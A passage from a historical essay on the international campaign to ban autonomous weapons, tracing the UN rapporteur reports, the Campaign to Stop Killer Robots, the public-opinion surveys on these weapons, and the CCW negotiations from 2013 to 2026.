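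Alston's report is also one of the clearest records of academic arguments reaching the United Nations. His footnotes cite Arkin, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow, along with Singer's *Wired for War* and the risk study funded by the US Navy. He asked who would be responsible if a robot killed civilians: the programmer, the officers who approved the program, the commander, or a soldier who could have intervened. He repeated the worry that robots would make wars easier to start. He also cited research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled two uncrewed aircraft at once, which suggested that one person would struggle to supervise a swarm, as some plans proposed.

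Alston's one significant mistake, which many later writers shared, was to place the problem a little further in the future than it was. He wrote that no armed robotic system had operated against targets on more than a "semi-automated" basis, and he listed Harpy among the weapons whose targets a human chooses. But Harpy selects its own radar targets, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode had destroyed an American F-18 seven years earlier.

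Alston wanted the UN secretary-general to convene officers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to work out standards, but he did not ask for a ban. He thought robotic weapons should be at least as safe as comparable crewed ones, armies should test them before use, and the machines should record what they did for investigators. Arkin could have accepted all of this. Alston left the experts to discuss whether anyone should ever fully automate lethal force.

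In 2012, the British organisation Article 36 became the first disarmament group to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Carpenter. The group took its name from the treaty article that requires governments to review new weapons. It argued that weapons set off automatically by a victim's presence can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians, and it connected future robots with sensor-triggered weapons already in service.

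The comparison was shrewd because it placed autonomous weapons in the same family as landmines, which the disarmament groups understood better than anyone, and required no assumption about artificial minds. Phil Lemmons had called autonomous weapons booby traps in 1985 to make a point about responsibility, though there is no sign that Article 36 had read him. The statement was still a little defensive. Article 36 conceded that some people might dismiss armed robots as science fiction, and answered that armies already had systems needing less and less human control.

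### Two documents in one week

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them.

The report seems to have publicly launched a plan that was already under way, because representatives of seven organisations had met in New York on 19 October to establish the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Still, Human Rights Watch's support mattered a good deal. It had helped to lead the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, both of which had led to treaties, so its report was harder for diplomats to dismiss.

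Human Rights Watch adapted the academics' arguments for governments. Sparrow had argued that someone must answer for a killing out of respect for the person killed. Human Rights Watch argued that if courts can't hold anyone accountable, the law loses some of its power to deter future crimes. This argument is less ambitious philosophically and easier to present to diplomats. It also doesn't require a machine with reasons of its own, as Sparrow's did, since a prosecutor may fail to convict anyone simply because ten people each did a small part of the work.

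Human Rights Watch also argued that machines would lack the human qualities that restrain both lawful and unlawful killing. Arkin had pointed to soldiers' anger and fear as reasons to prefer robots. Human Rights Watch replied, in effect, that a machine without anger would also lack mercy. Neither side had figures for how often mercy prevents a killing or anger causes one.

Two days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which defined autonomous weapons and set out the approvals they would need. A directive takes longer than two days to write and clear, so Human Rights Watch did not cause it. But the timing helped the campaign a great deal, because anyone who called autonomous weapons science fiction now had to explain why the Pentagon had issued rules for them.

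The directive requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say what level is appropriate, and it does not say that a human must approve each attack. Several of its engineering rules deal with problems that military writers and computer scientists had raised years before:

- Testing must be realistic and must allow for an enemy who adapts. CPSR had doubted in the 1980s that anyone could test for every trick.
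- If a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not choose new targets. Singer had expected armies to make an exception for exactly this situation.
- Operators must get clear information about what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. An officer directing Patriot batteries in 2003 had lacked, at the least, a firm grasp of what mode they were in.

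The directive is more careful than its critics sometimes acknowledged, but its safeguards are mostly approvals within one government. SIPRI had made the same complaint about national weapons reviews after the Lucerne conference in 1974. A future secretary of defense could also change the policy or waive parts of it. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty because it would bind other countries and later American governments.

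On 22 April 2013, 60 representatives of 33 organisations from ten countries met in London to plan their work, and the campaign launched publicly there the next day. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was its first coordinator. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, was among those who spoke for it.

At the launch, Article 36 pressed the British government on its promise to keep weapons under human control. Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, wanted a policy requiring "meaningful human control over every individual attack", according to International Business Times UK's *Rage Against The Machines*. For a decade, military officials had promised to keep a human in the loop while the human's role shrank. The word "meaningful" was meant to stop this, but it still had to be defined.

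By 28 June, barely eight months after the meeting in New York, the campaign was briefing the UN secretary-general's advisory board on disarmament. Speaking for the campaign, Brehm (2013) called for a comprehensive pre-emptive ban.

### Banning a weapon before armies use it

Campaigners' favourite precedent was the ban on blinding lasers. In October 1995, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had already offered such a weapon for sale, and the US Army had been developing laser systems that critics believed would blind soldiers. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against blinding lasers, and the American government changed its position. The ban was in place before any army had used these weapons widely.

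The precedent countered the objection that it makes no sense to ban a weapon that does not yet exist, and it came from the same treaty that would later deal with autonomous weapons. It also suggested a way around the problem experts had described at Lucerne, that a new weapon is always either too new to judge or already established. At the London launch, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch wanted a ban before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine" made one impossible (Human Rights Watch, 2013).

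But blinding lasers were unusually easy to give up, because an army without them can still shoot the same soldiers. The officers and planners who wrote about autonomous weapons believed that the slower side would lose the war, which made those weapons harder to give up. The harm from blinding lasers is also simpler to explain. Nearly everybody can imagine going blind, while the objection to an autonomous weapon concerns how the decision to shoot somebody is made.

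The two weapons also differ in what a treaty has to describe. The 1995 protocol covers lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not those that soldiers use to measure distance or guide bombs, even if one incidentally injures someone's eyes. Drafters could distinguish forbidden lasers from permitted ones by their purpose, but the forbidden and permitted versions of an autonomous weapon may be the same gun with a different software setting.

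Relying on this precedent gave campaigners another reason to describe autonomous weapons as future weapons. To avoid sounding like science fiction, they also had to show that this future was close. Phalanx and Harpy were very useful for showing this, but they were awkward examples for campaigners describing autonomous weapons as future weapons, because both systems already existed.

### A frightening name and a friendly robot

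The campaigners chose their name despite having worried about ridicule because, according to Carpenter, the ridicule had arrived anyway. Journalists were going to write about the Terminator whatever the campaigners called themselves, so the campaigners adopted the insult. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, compared this to advice from a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought it effective to mention science fiction once and then move on to real weapons.

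The campaigners wrote "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary readers would understand it. With governments and military lawyers, they said "fully autonomous weapons" and talked about distinction, proportionality and human control. Wareham told Carpenter that they had written in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator, and that they kept having to repeat it. Their logo showed gears and crosshairs, with no red-eyed skeleton. They used humour to make clear that they had nothing against robots in general, and their mascot was a harmless robot named David Wreckham.

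Editors were not very cooperative. Carpenter found that they, rather than the campaigners who wrote the articles, usually picked the headlines and film stills. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), published the day *Losing Humanity* came out, began with a warning about "Hollywood-style robots". Some of the people quickest to bring up Hollywood were opponents of a ban, who did it to suggest that campaigners were frightening the public. The disarmament groups had feared this when they refused ICRAC.

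Carpenter may be a little generous to the campaign here. Her references include two 2014 articles by Wareham, one on the campaign's website praising the messages of a new *RoboCop* film and one for Human Rights Watch titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". In January 2013, Tom Malinowski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, posted a parody of *Terminator 2* during a debate among legal bloggers, though Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013) notes that he did so in a personal capacity. Carpenter suggested there that such jokes make an argument less tense and remind opponents that they enjoy the same films. So the rule was closer to keeping Terminators out of the formal case than to avoiding them everywhere.

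Campaigners kept the possibility of machines taking over out of their formal case, a choice Peter Asaro told Carpenter was deliberate. It was the best-known fear about autonomous weapons, familiar from *Colossus* and the *Terminator* films, and the one most likely to make diplomats stop listening. Campaigners also didn't need it, because a gun that can't recognise a surrendering soldier is objectionable even if it never disobeys anyone.

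The decision made sense, but it gave a campaign anxious to avoid talk of rebellion reason to say little about runaway machines of any sort, including the kind that had worried Wiener, Kahn and CPSR, which can do harm without any ambition. The campaign mostly stressed arguments about civilians, accountability, dignity and the temptation to go to war. Sceptics could still point to its name. Whatever is in the campaign's legal papers, "killer robots" suggests a machine that kills on its own account, which is the habit of speech Heffernan objects to.

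### Whether the label or the films frightened people

Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon directive, has wondered whether people would fear these weapons at all if James Cameron had never made his films, according to ICDS (2018). Carpenter had tried to find out in May 2013, a month after the launch, when the polling company YouGov put two of her questions to 1,000 Americans chosen to resemble the population.

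In the survey reported in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), respondents were first told that a human controls a drone remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". Asked how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war, 39 per cent were strongly opposed, 16 per cent somewhat opposed, 16 per cent somewhat in favour, 10 per cent strongly in favour and 18 per cent unsure. In answer to the second question, 53 per cent supported the campaign for a treaty and 19 per cent opposed it.

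She built two tests into the survey. YouGov showed some people a neutral term for the weapons and others a more alarming one. It also asked everyone which films they had seen from a list of popular ones, including *The Terminator*, but asked half of them before the weapons questions and half after. If the films frighten people, those who had just been reminded of them should be more hostile to the weapons.

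Neither change made a significant difference, and people who had seen *The Terminator* were no more opposed than people who had not. Carpenter concluded that the campaign was drawing on a fear people already had, and that killer robots are frightening in themselves.

The result is useful, but the survey was a weaker test of the name than it seems. The first question compared "robotic weapons" with "lethal robots", and "killer robots" appeared only in the second, as part of the campaign's name. All respondents had also just read a description of machines that decide to fire by themselves, which is alarming whatever the machines are called. With only about 500 people in each half, a survey with this margin of error would probably not detect a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

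Testing whether a reminder changes people's answers is also different from testing whether films shaped their opinions over thirty years. People who have never watched *The Terminator* still know roughly what it is about, and if the film has influenced almost everyone, comparing viewers with non-viewers will not detect that influence. One undecided respondent, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), was worried about errors, "Or the terminator in real life."

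Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement or for someone to be accountable, and few mentioned films. This is probably her best evidence against the idea that Hollywood explains the opposition, although people do not always know where their opinions come from.

With Kevin Young, a colleague at Massachusetts, she later published a fuller analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* (2018), which they summarised for Good Authority. It uses the same design as the 2013 survey and probably the same data, so it is better seen as a closer look than as a second experiment. They again found no overall effect from the label or the reminder. But people who had seen many science-fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first.

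Young and Carpenter infer that fiction matters only to people who consume a lot of it. They may be right, but the study did not randomly assign people to watch twenty science-fiction films, so the fans may already have differed from everyone else, for instance by knowing more about computers. The order of the questions was random, which makes the stronger reaction among fans who had been reminded of science fiction more convincing, but that result comes from a small part of the sample and would need repeating.

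Experiments that expose people to a story can find larger effects than surveys that ask what they remember watching. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. The experiments were not about weapons, but they are a reason not to conclude from Carpenter's surveys that fiction has no political effect.

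### The argument over the public conscience

Carpenter had a legal reason for measuring public opinion. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch had invoked the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public ...". If most people found autonomous weapons abhorrent, campaigners could argue that the law already disfavors them.

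Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that opinion was so settled. In an experiment reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), he asked some Americans a question much like Carpenter's and gave others extra information first. He told some that the weapons would protect American troops. He told some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Among those given no extra information, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more useful or necessary, and Horowitz concluded that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

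Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that telling people a weapon works well and saves their own soldiers makes a survey question leading. Horowitz had not told anyone that the weapons might kill civilians or malfunction, which her own respondents had worried about. Her main objection was that he had measured the wrong thing, because a conscience is supposed to hold out against self-interest. Finding that people are tempted by self-interest does not prove that they have no moral objection. Some people, for example, will approve of torture if a survey assures them that it will stop a bomb.

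Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the conscience directly. He wanted to know whether opinion would hold once politicians and generals began making their case, as they certainly would. Carpenter had already found people opposed to the weapons, and he expected a condition in which they performed badly to increase that opposition, so he left it out. He also pointed out that Carpenter's question was not neutral either, because someone who dislikes all weapons would oppose autonomous ones too, and her survey could not separate the two objections.

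Carpenter's survey is a better guide to what Americans thought before anyone had tried to persuade them, while Horowitz's experiment better shows how easily a government could change their minds. For the legal argument, her point about self-interest is strong, but his result still matters because protecting soldiers' lives is a moral reason as well as a selfish one. Arkin's claim that robots could save foreign civilians is also a moral reason, but Carpenter found that hardly any of the weapons' supporters gave it, and that they mostly wanted to protect Americans.

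Carpenter wrote that 50 per cent of Horowitz's respondents stayed opposed even after he had made the weapons sound necessary and effective. That figure needs care, because it is no lower than the 48 per cent who were opposed without any encouragement to support the weapons. If both numbers are right, the extra support must have come mainly from people who had been unsure, which would help her case more than she claimed.

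She also reported that active-duty troops were the most opposed, but a sample of 1,000 adults that matched the American population would include only about six of them. Unless YouGov deliberately recruited more, that is too few for the finding to be reliable.

Both surveys covered only Americans, so they couldn't show what people elsewhere thought. Later polls included other countries. In 2015, the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group in Canada, surveyed more than 1,000 people from 54 countries. *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (Corpuz-Bosshart, 2015) reports that 67 per cent of them wanted a worldwide ban. The sample averaged fewer than 20 people per country, and people who answer a robotics group's questions may not be typical of their countries.

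The research company Ipsos conducted the largest polls. Its *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* gives the results of a December 2018 survey, which the campaign commissioned, and of a similar one from January 2017.

| Survey | Opposed (%) | In favour or not opposed (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, United States, May 2013 | 55 | 26 | 18 |
| Horowitz, United States, no extra information | 48 | 38 | 15 |
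| Ipsos, several countries, January 2017 | 56 | 24 | 19 |
| Ipsos, 26 countries, December 2018 | 61 | 22 | 17 |

The questions and samples differ, so the table can't establish a trend, but more people opposed the weapons than favoured them in each survey. Of the opponents in 2018, 66 per cent said that letting machines kill crossed a moral line. Ipsos asked about using the weapons, but Human Rights Watch (2019) began its press release by saying that people opposed developing them, which is a broader claim.

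Opinion varied widely between countries. In the 2018 poll, half of Indian respondents and 41 per cent of Israelis supported autonomous weapons, while 78 per cent of Turks opposed them. Researchers know little about why, or whether stories play a part. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier work had catalogued stories about intelligent machines without establishing whether they resonate in different countries. To find out, they surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in 2022–23. An explanation of public fear that starts from *The Terminator*, an American film, may not hold elsewhere.

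Public opposition does not decide policy. In the poll, 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed autonomous weapons, one of the highest figures recorded, but their army had been testing its sentry gun on the northern border since 2010.

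## What the United Nations talks kept and left out, 2013–2026

On 30 May 2013, five weeks after the campaign's launch in London, Christof Heyns raised autonomous weapons with governments at the UN Human Rights Council. Heyns, a South African lawyer, had succeeded Philip Alston as special rapporteur. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Over the next thirteen years, diplomats turned some of his arguments into draft rules and left out others.

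### The arguments Heyns collected

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, drew on Arkin, Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow and Singer. He cited no fiction, unless one counts a law article that borrows its title from an Asimov novel. Most of the arguments he listed are older than the academics who supplied them:

- Speed: a supervisor may be unable to override a robot that decides in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor can't see.
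- Unpredictability: a machine in open surroundings may do things nobody foresaw, especially when it meets other autonomous machines.
- Recognition: a robot would have trouble telling whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering, or whether a man holding a large piece of metal is a fighter.
- Responsibility: programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians all contribute to what the weapon does, and it may be impractical or unfair to convict any of them.
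- Easier wars: a government that risks no soldiers may fight more often.
- Spread: criminals and armed groups could capture or hack the weapons, and rulers could turn them on their own people.
- Dignity: a human being should weigh each decision to kill and bear the moral cost of it.

Heyns put dignity above the rest. He argued that if it is wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, using one can't be justified, however well it performs. This objection is the hardest to prove, and Heyns relied on comparisons to support it. He noted, for example, that courts avoid trying people in their absence, and he thought countries had banned landmines partly because a machine should not have the power of life and death. The landmine comparison is doubtful, because the campaign against mines relied mainly on the injuries they did to civilians.

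He also answered the objection that other weapons, too, make war safer for soldiers. He wrote that reducing a risk is different from removing it, and that when one side can lose only money, "one-sided killing" may describe the conflict better than "war". But remotely operated drones already remove the risk to their pilots.

Heyns dismissed the fear of machine takeover in one sentence, saying that sentient robots were "not currently in the picture". The campaigners worried that films would make people laugh at the subject, but Heyns was concerned that they would lead people to trust real machines too much.

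He asked for national moratoria on testing, producing and using the weapons until countries had agreed on a framework. Twenty states replied in the debate, and several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the question. That choice narrowed the subject, because the Human Rights Council can discuss police forces and killings in peacetime, while the CCW deals with weapons used in armed conflict and has little to do with whether a country should be fighting at all.

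### Arkin and Sharkey in front of the diplomats

The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, with 87 countries present. The fullest account is *Report on Activities* by the campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2014), who was not neutral but kept detailed notes.

On the first afternoon, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey repeated their dispute over whether a machine could obey the law of war better than soldiers. Arkin called human beings "the weakest point in the kill chain". Sharkey answered that no formula existed for weighing a military gain against lives, and that nobody knew what would happen when two sides' machines met.

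The two men disagreed less than the staging suggested, and mainly about whether the research was worth doing. Arkin thought a ban premature, but he supported Heyns's moratorium and agreed that no army should use autonomous weapons until the weapons could comply with the law. When the chair invited questions, nobody spoke for a while. Then Jody Williams asked when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties.

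Speakers at the talks still brought up fiction. Brazil's ambassador opened the session on ethics by calling Asimov's three laws "fundamental", and that afternoon a legal expert, Nils Melzer, told delegates not to get carried away by the Terminator. Paul Scharre warned them against treating machines as people, since a weapon only responds to inputs. The American delegation agreed that people set the criteria and the machine matches what it detects against them. Phil Lemmons had used the same idea in 1985 to hold leaders responsible. The idea is also useful to governments, because it is easier to argue that existing law already covers every attack if machines never decide anything.

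In 2014, delegates still raised some arguments that later disappeared from the talks. Pakistan asked about the ethics of lowering the threshold for war, and Japan warned that the weapons might lower it. An American delegate said that someone unscrupulous working in a garage might soon put a weapon on a robot vacuum cleaner.

Five states called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The Czech Republic suggested a narrower ban that would cover machines that search for and destroy targets with no human in the loop but would exempt aircraft defences. Matthew Waxman, a law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, thought new law was unnecessary, while Heyns told the meeting that lawyers would need new concepts, as the Arms Control Association reported.

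### One phrase for several objections

Most speakers took up the concept of meaningful human control. Article 36, the organisation that proposed it, explains in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* that it wanted to discuss what people do in an attack, which concerns every country, rather than advanced machines that only a few countries might own. The phrase also meant that campaigners did not have to define a robot.

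Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for two hours to destroy any radar it finds. Sharkey would ask whether the munition can tell a military radar from a civilian one. Sparrow would ask whether the commander controls it well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does, and Wiener would ask whether he could stop it in time. Asaro would ask whether anybody had thought about the radar's crew as people. All four critics could ask for "meaningful human control", meaning a person who knows what the target is, has time to think and can answer for the result. Sauer wrote in 2016 that countries and campaigners repeated the phrase almost like a mantra.

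Combining the objections under "meaningful human control" made it harder to see which one a weapon failed to meet. If the valley is empty desert and the radars are all military, the munition may meet Sharkey's objection, and perhaps Sparrow's, but not Asaro's. A government can then say that control was meaningful and a campaigner can disagree, with both using the phrase correctly. Germany supported the idea in 2014 but asked what it meant. Waxman pointed out that the idea might cast doubt on many weapons already in service.

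Agreeing to the phrase "meaningful human control" also committed a government to very little. In 2014 Britain said it was committed to such control over all weapons. It was not among the 50 states that called for treaty negotiations in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*.

The phrase did not address the argument that autonomous weapons make war easier. A drone whose operator approves every shot is fully under human control, but it keeps the attacker's soldiers as safe as an autonomous weapon would.

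The experts' drafts also dropped the word "meaningful". The Pentagon had preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Sauer objected that an army might sometimes consider no judgement at all appropriate. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that by September 2025 delegates were arguing over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". That phrase combines the campaigners' word "control" with the Pentagon's "appropriate".

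### Three texts side by side

In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. In May 2021, the Red Cross recommended new treaty rules, including two outright bans. In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted a report based on its December 2025 draft.

| Older argument | Guiding principles, 2019 | Red Cross recommendations, 2021 | Experts' draft, December 2025 |
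|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | General duty to obey the law of war | No attacks on people; limits on other targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature | No attacks on civilians; limits on types of target, area, duration and number of attacks |
| Responsibility | Stays with people across the weapon's life | No separate rule | Stays with people; states must investigate incidents |
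| Predictability | Risk assessments | Ban on weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Ban on use if the effects are impossible to anticipate and limit as the law requires |
| Surrender | Absent | Covered by the ban on attacking people | Absent |
| Easier wars | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Machine takeover | Absent, but a warning not to treat machines as people | Absent, but people must be able to switch a weapon off | Absent, but weapons need an off switch or a way to disable themselves |
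| Home-built weapons | Absent, but states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring weapons | Absent | Absent |

The talks kept the earlier concern about predictability more fully than any other. The 2025 draft asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for instance by learning during use. This addresses both the machine in Andreas Matthias's paper, which keeps learning after its last test, and Sheckley's watchbirds. The draft also asks for controls that operators can understand and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.

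Under the rule on switching weapons off, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" weakens the rule because it allows a weapon that nobody can call back, as long as the weapon eventually destroys or disables itself. Self-destruction would have prevented the disaster in Laumer's story of the buried tank, but it doesn't help a soldier who surrenders three minutes after launch.

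The draft's position on responsibility matches Lemmons's. Under the draft, nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, which rules out the excuse that the computer did it. This rule doesn't resolve Sparrow's objection that blaming the commander might be unfair. The practical requirements do more to address it, because a commander who has been trained in a weapon's limits, and has set where and for how long it operates, has less reason to call the result a surprise.

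Surrender is the most serious omission. The general duty to obey the law of war covers it, but the draft doesn't explain how a machine would recognise it. In August 2026, the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Those words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The proposal would avoid the problem of recognising surrender by keeping the machine from attacking people. The ICRC also warned that such weapons could pass to police forces and armed groups.

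The experts' text had lost other provisions by then. An earlier version limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, but the July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC wanted the limit back so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law.

In the final week of the experts' talks, the chair removed another paragraph, which asked states not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that countries already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia was disappointed that the text did not deal with transfers or with the risk of weapons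 falling into the wrong hands.

The CCW can regulate a type of weapon or where an army uses it, but nobody has proposed a weapons rule that would keep a government from going to war too readily. That is probably why the argument that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start disappeared from the talks.

### The swarm replaces the skeleton

Cheap weapons in the hands of murderers hardly appear in the drafts, yet they were the subject of the best-known film made for the talks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells the story in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Human Rights Watch had written to him in February 2013 about robots that might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. He came to think that this emphasis on errors was misplaced.

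Russell addressed the CCW in 2015. Campaigners were telling diplomats that autonomous weapons might arrive in 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". He described a flying machine smaller than a tin of shoe polish, with three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them. Because none would need an operator, the container's owner could release them all at once, so Russell classed them as potential weapons of mass destruction.

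He also thought such a weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car, because it doesn't have to work every time. If each one works 80 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is 99.2 per cent. But this calculation leaves out bystanders. If some of the failures kill a bystander, sending three machines instead of one triples the expected number of bystander deaths, which an army bound by the law of war, unlike a terrorist, has to take into account.

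In July 2015, Russell and others published an open letter calling for a ban. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for anyone to buy. Eventually 4,667 artificial intelligence researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed the letter.

The letter was a forecast, but Russell decided that slides and petitions would not replace the Terminator as the popular image of autonomous weapons. He made *Slaughterbots* with film-makers and money from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies. The film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. In it, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone to an admiring audience, and then unknown attackers use swarms of the drones to kill members of Congress and university students. Some of Russell's colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

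*Slaughterbots* reverses the oldest objection to these weapons, that they kill the wrong people. The machines in Dick's and Miller's stories do so because they can't recognise anyone, but the film's drones find exactly the people their owners want dead. The plot also doesn't depend on machines that have minds or rebel. The film worked as publicity. It had millions of views, and news editors gradually began to use stills from it instead of pictures of Terminators.

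The complaint about science fiction persisted. Russell recalls the Russian ambassador angrily asking why they were discussing autonomous weapons, since "such weapons cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years!" Campaigners had given the same estimate two years earlier.

Scharre made a better objection that December. He accepted that the drone was feasible, but argued that the plot needed several unlikely things to happen together. Governments would have to mass-produce the drones for use against civilians and then lose control of them to terrorists able to organise huge attacks, and nobody would have developed a defence. He was right that a sketch of a weapon doesn't show how well jammers, nets or police work would stop it. But a much smaller attack than the one in the film could still be terrible.

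The American and British delegations answered Russell's broader case by arguing that automated targeting could be more accurate and so protect civilians. Russell replied that this holds only if armies use the new weapons in the same way as the old ones. If the new weapons are cheap, he argued, more people will use them, in more places and for worse reasons.

*Slaughterbots* also points to a different treaty from the one diplomats were drafting. The killers in the film are anonymous and would not care about human judgement or chains of command. In 2019, Russell and a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban considered a minimum weight and explosive charge for autonomous weapons, so that nobody could lawfully build small ones. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Under such a rule, large countries could have kept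 their robot tanks and submarines. Russell thought this better than nothing, but disliked accepting that machines may choose whom to kill. The experts' draft of December 2025 has no limit on size.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The number of states ready to go further grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and by August 2026 over 70 had done so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). During the review conference that November, Jurist reported the campaign's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. On the opening day, Edwards (2026) gave the campaign's worldwide figure as 130 in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. These are a campaign's counts, and being open to a treaty is weaker than wanting one, but nobody seems to have disputed that a majority wanted negotiations.

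All 128 parties to the CCW have to agree, however. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the week. He favours a treaty, and some of what he reports about closed meetings is second-hand. The main proposal changed as follows:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
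3. On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law. Few delegates knew what that was.
4. Overnight, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

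Russia had reportedly refused to accept either the word "negotiate" or the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November. The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

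The verb matters less than the document it applies to. In 2019, on Russia's proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty in 2024. Unlike that committee, the CCW's experts don't know what kind of document they are writing, and any state can object at the end.

Russia's stated reason in November was that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence interests. Its delegate had been warmer in September, calling the experts' draft "another step in the right direction" that needed some "fine-tuning".

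The United States preferred voluntary rules. Its delegate told the experts in September that the main work left was to make sure the text stated existing law correctly and presented nothing else as law, especially as countries belong to different treaties. The United States, for instance, has never joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. In 2014 its delegation had argued more broadly that autonomy could make attacks more accurate, and that if public opinion could outlaw a weapon, the law would change whenever opinion did.

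The American concern about wording has some merit. The chair admitted that some delegations did not regard certain terms as agreed terms in the law of war, though many others valued the paragraph containing them. If a treaty's members read such terms differently, it may restrain only the more scrupulous ones. The Russian argument is true but incomplete. The experts' draft also states that the law of war applies in full, but applying it to a machine requires decisions that the law doesn't settle, such as how long a weapon may search before the human judgement behind it is out of date. The argument also becomes circular when states remove whatever goes beyond existing law and then say that existing law is enough.

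Switzerland, which had chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a government statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The parties to the CCW have not banned a new type of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995, though they did agree a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) overlooks that protocol when it repeats the *Guardian*'s observation that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

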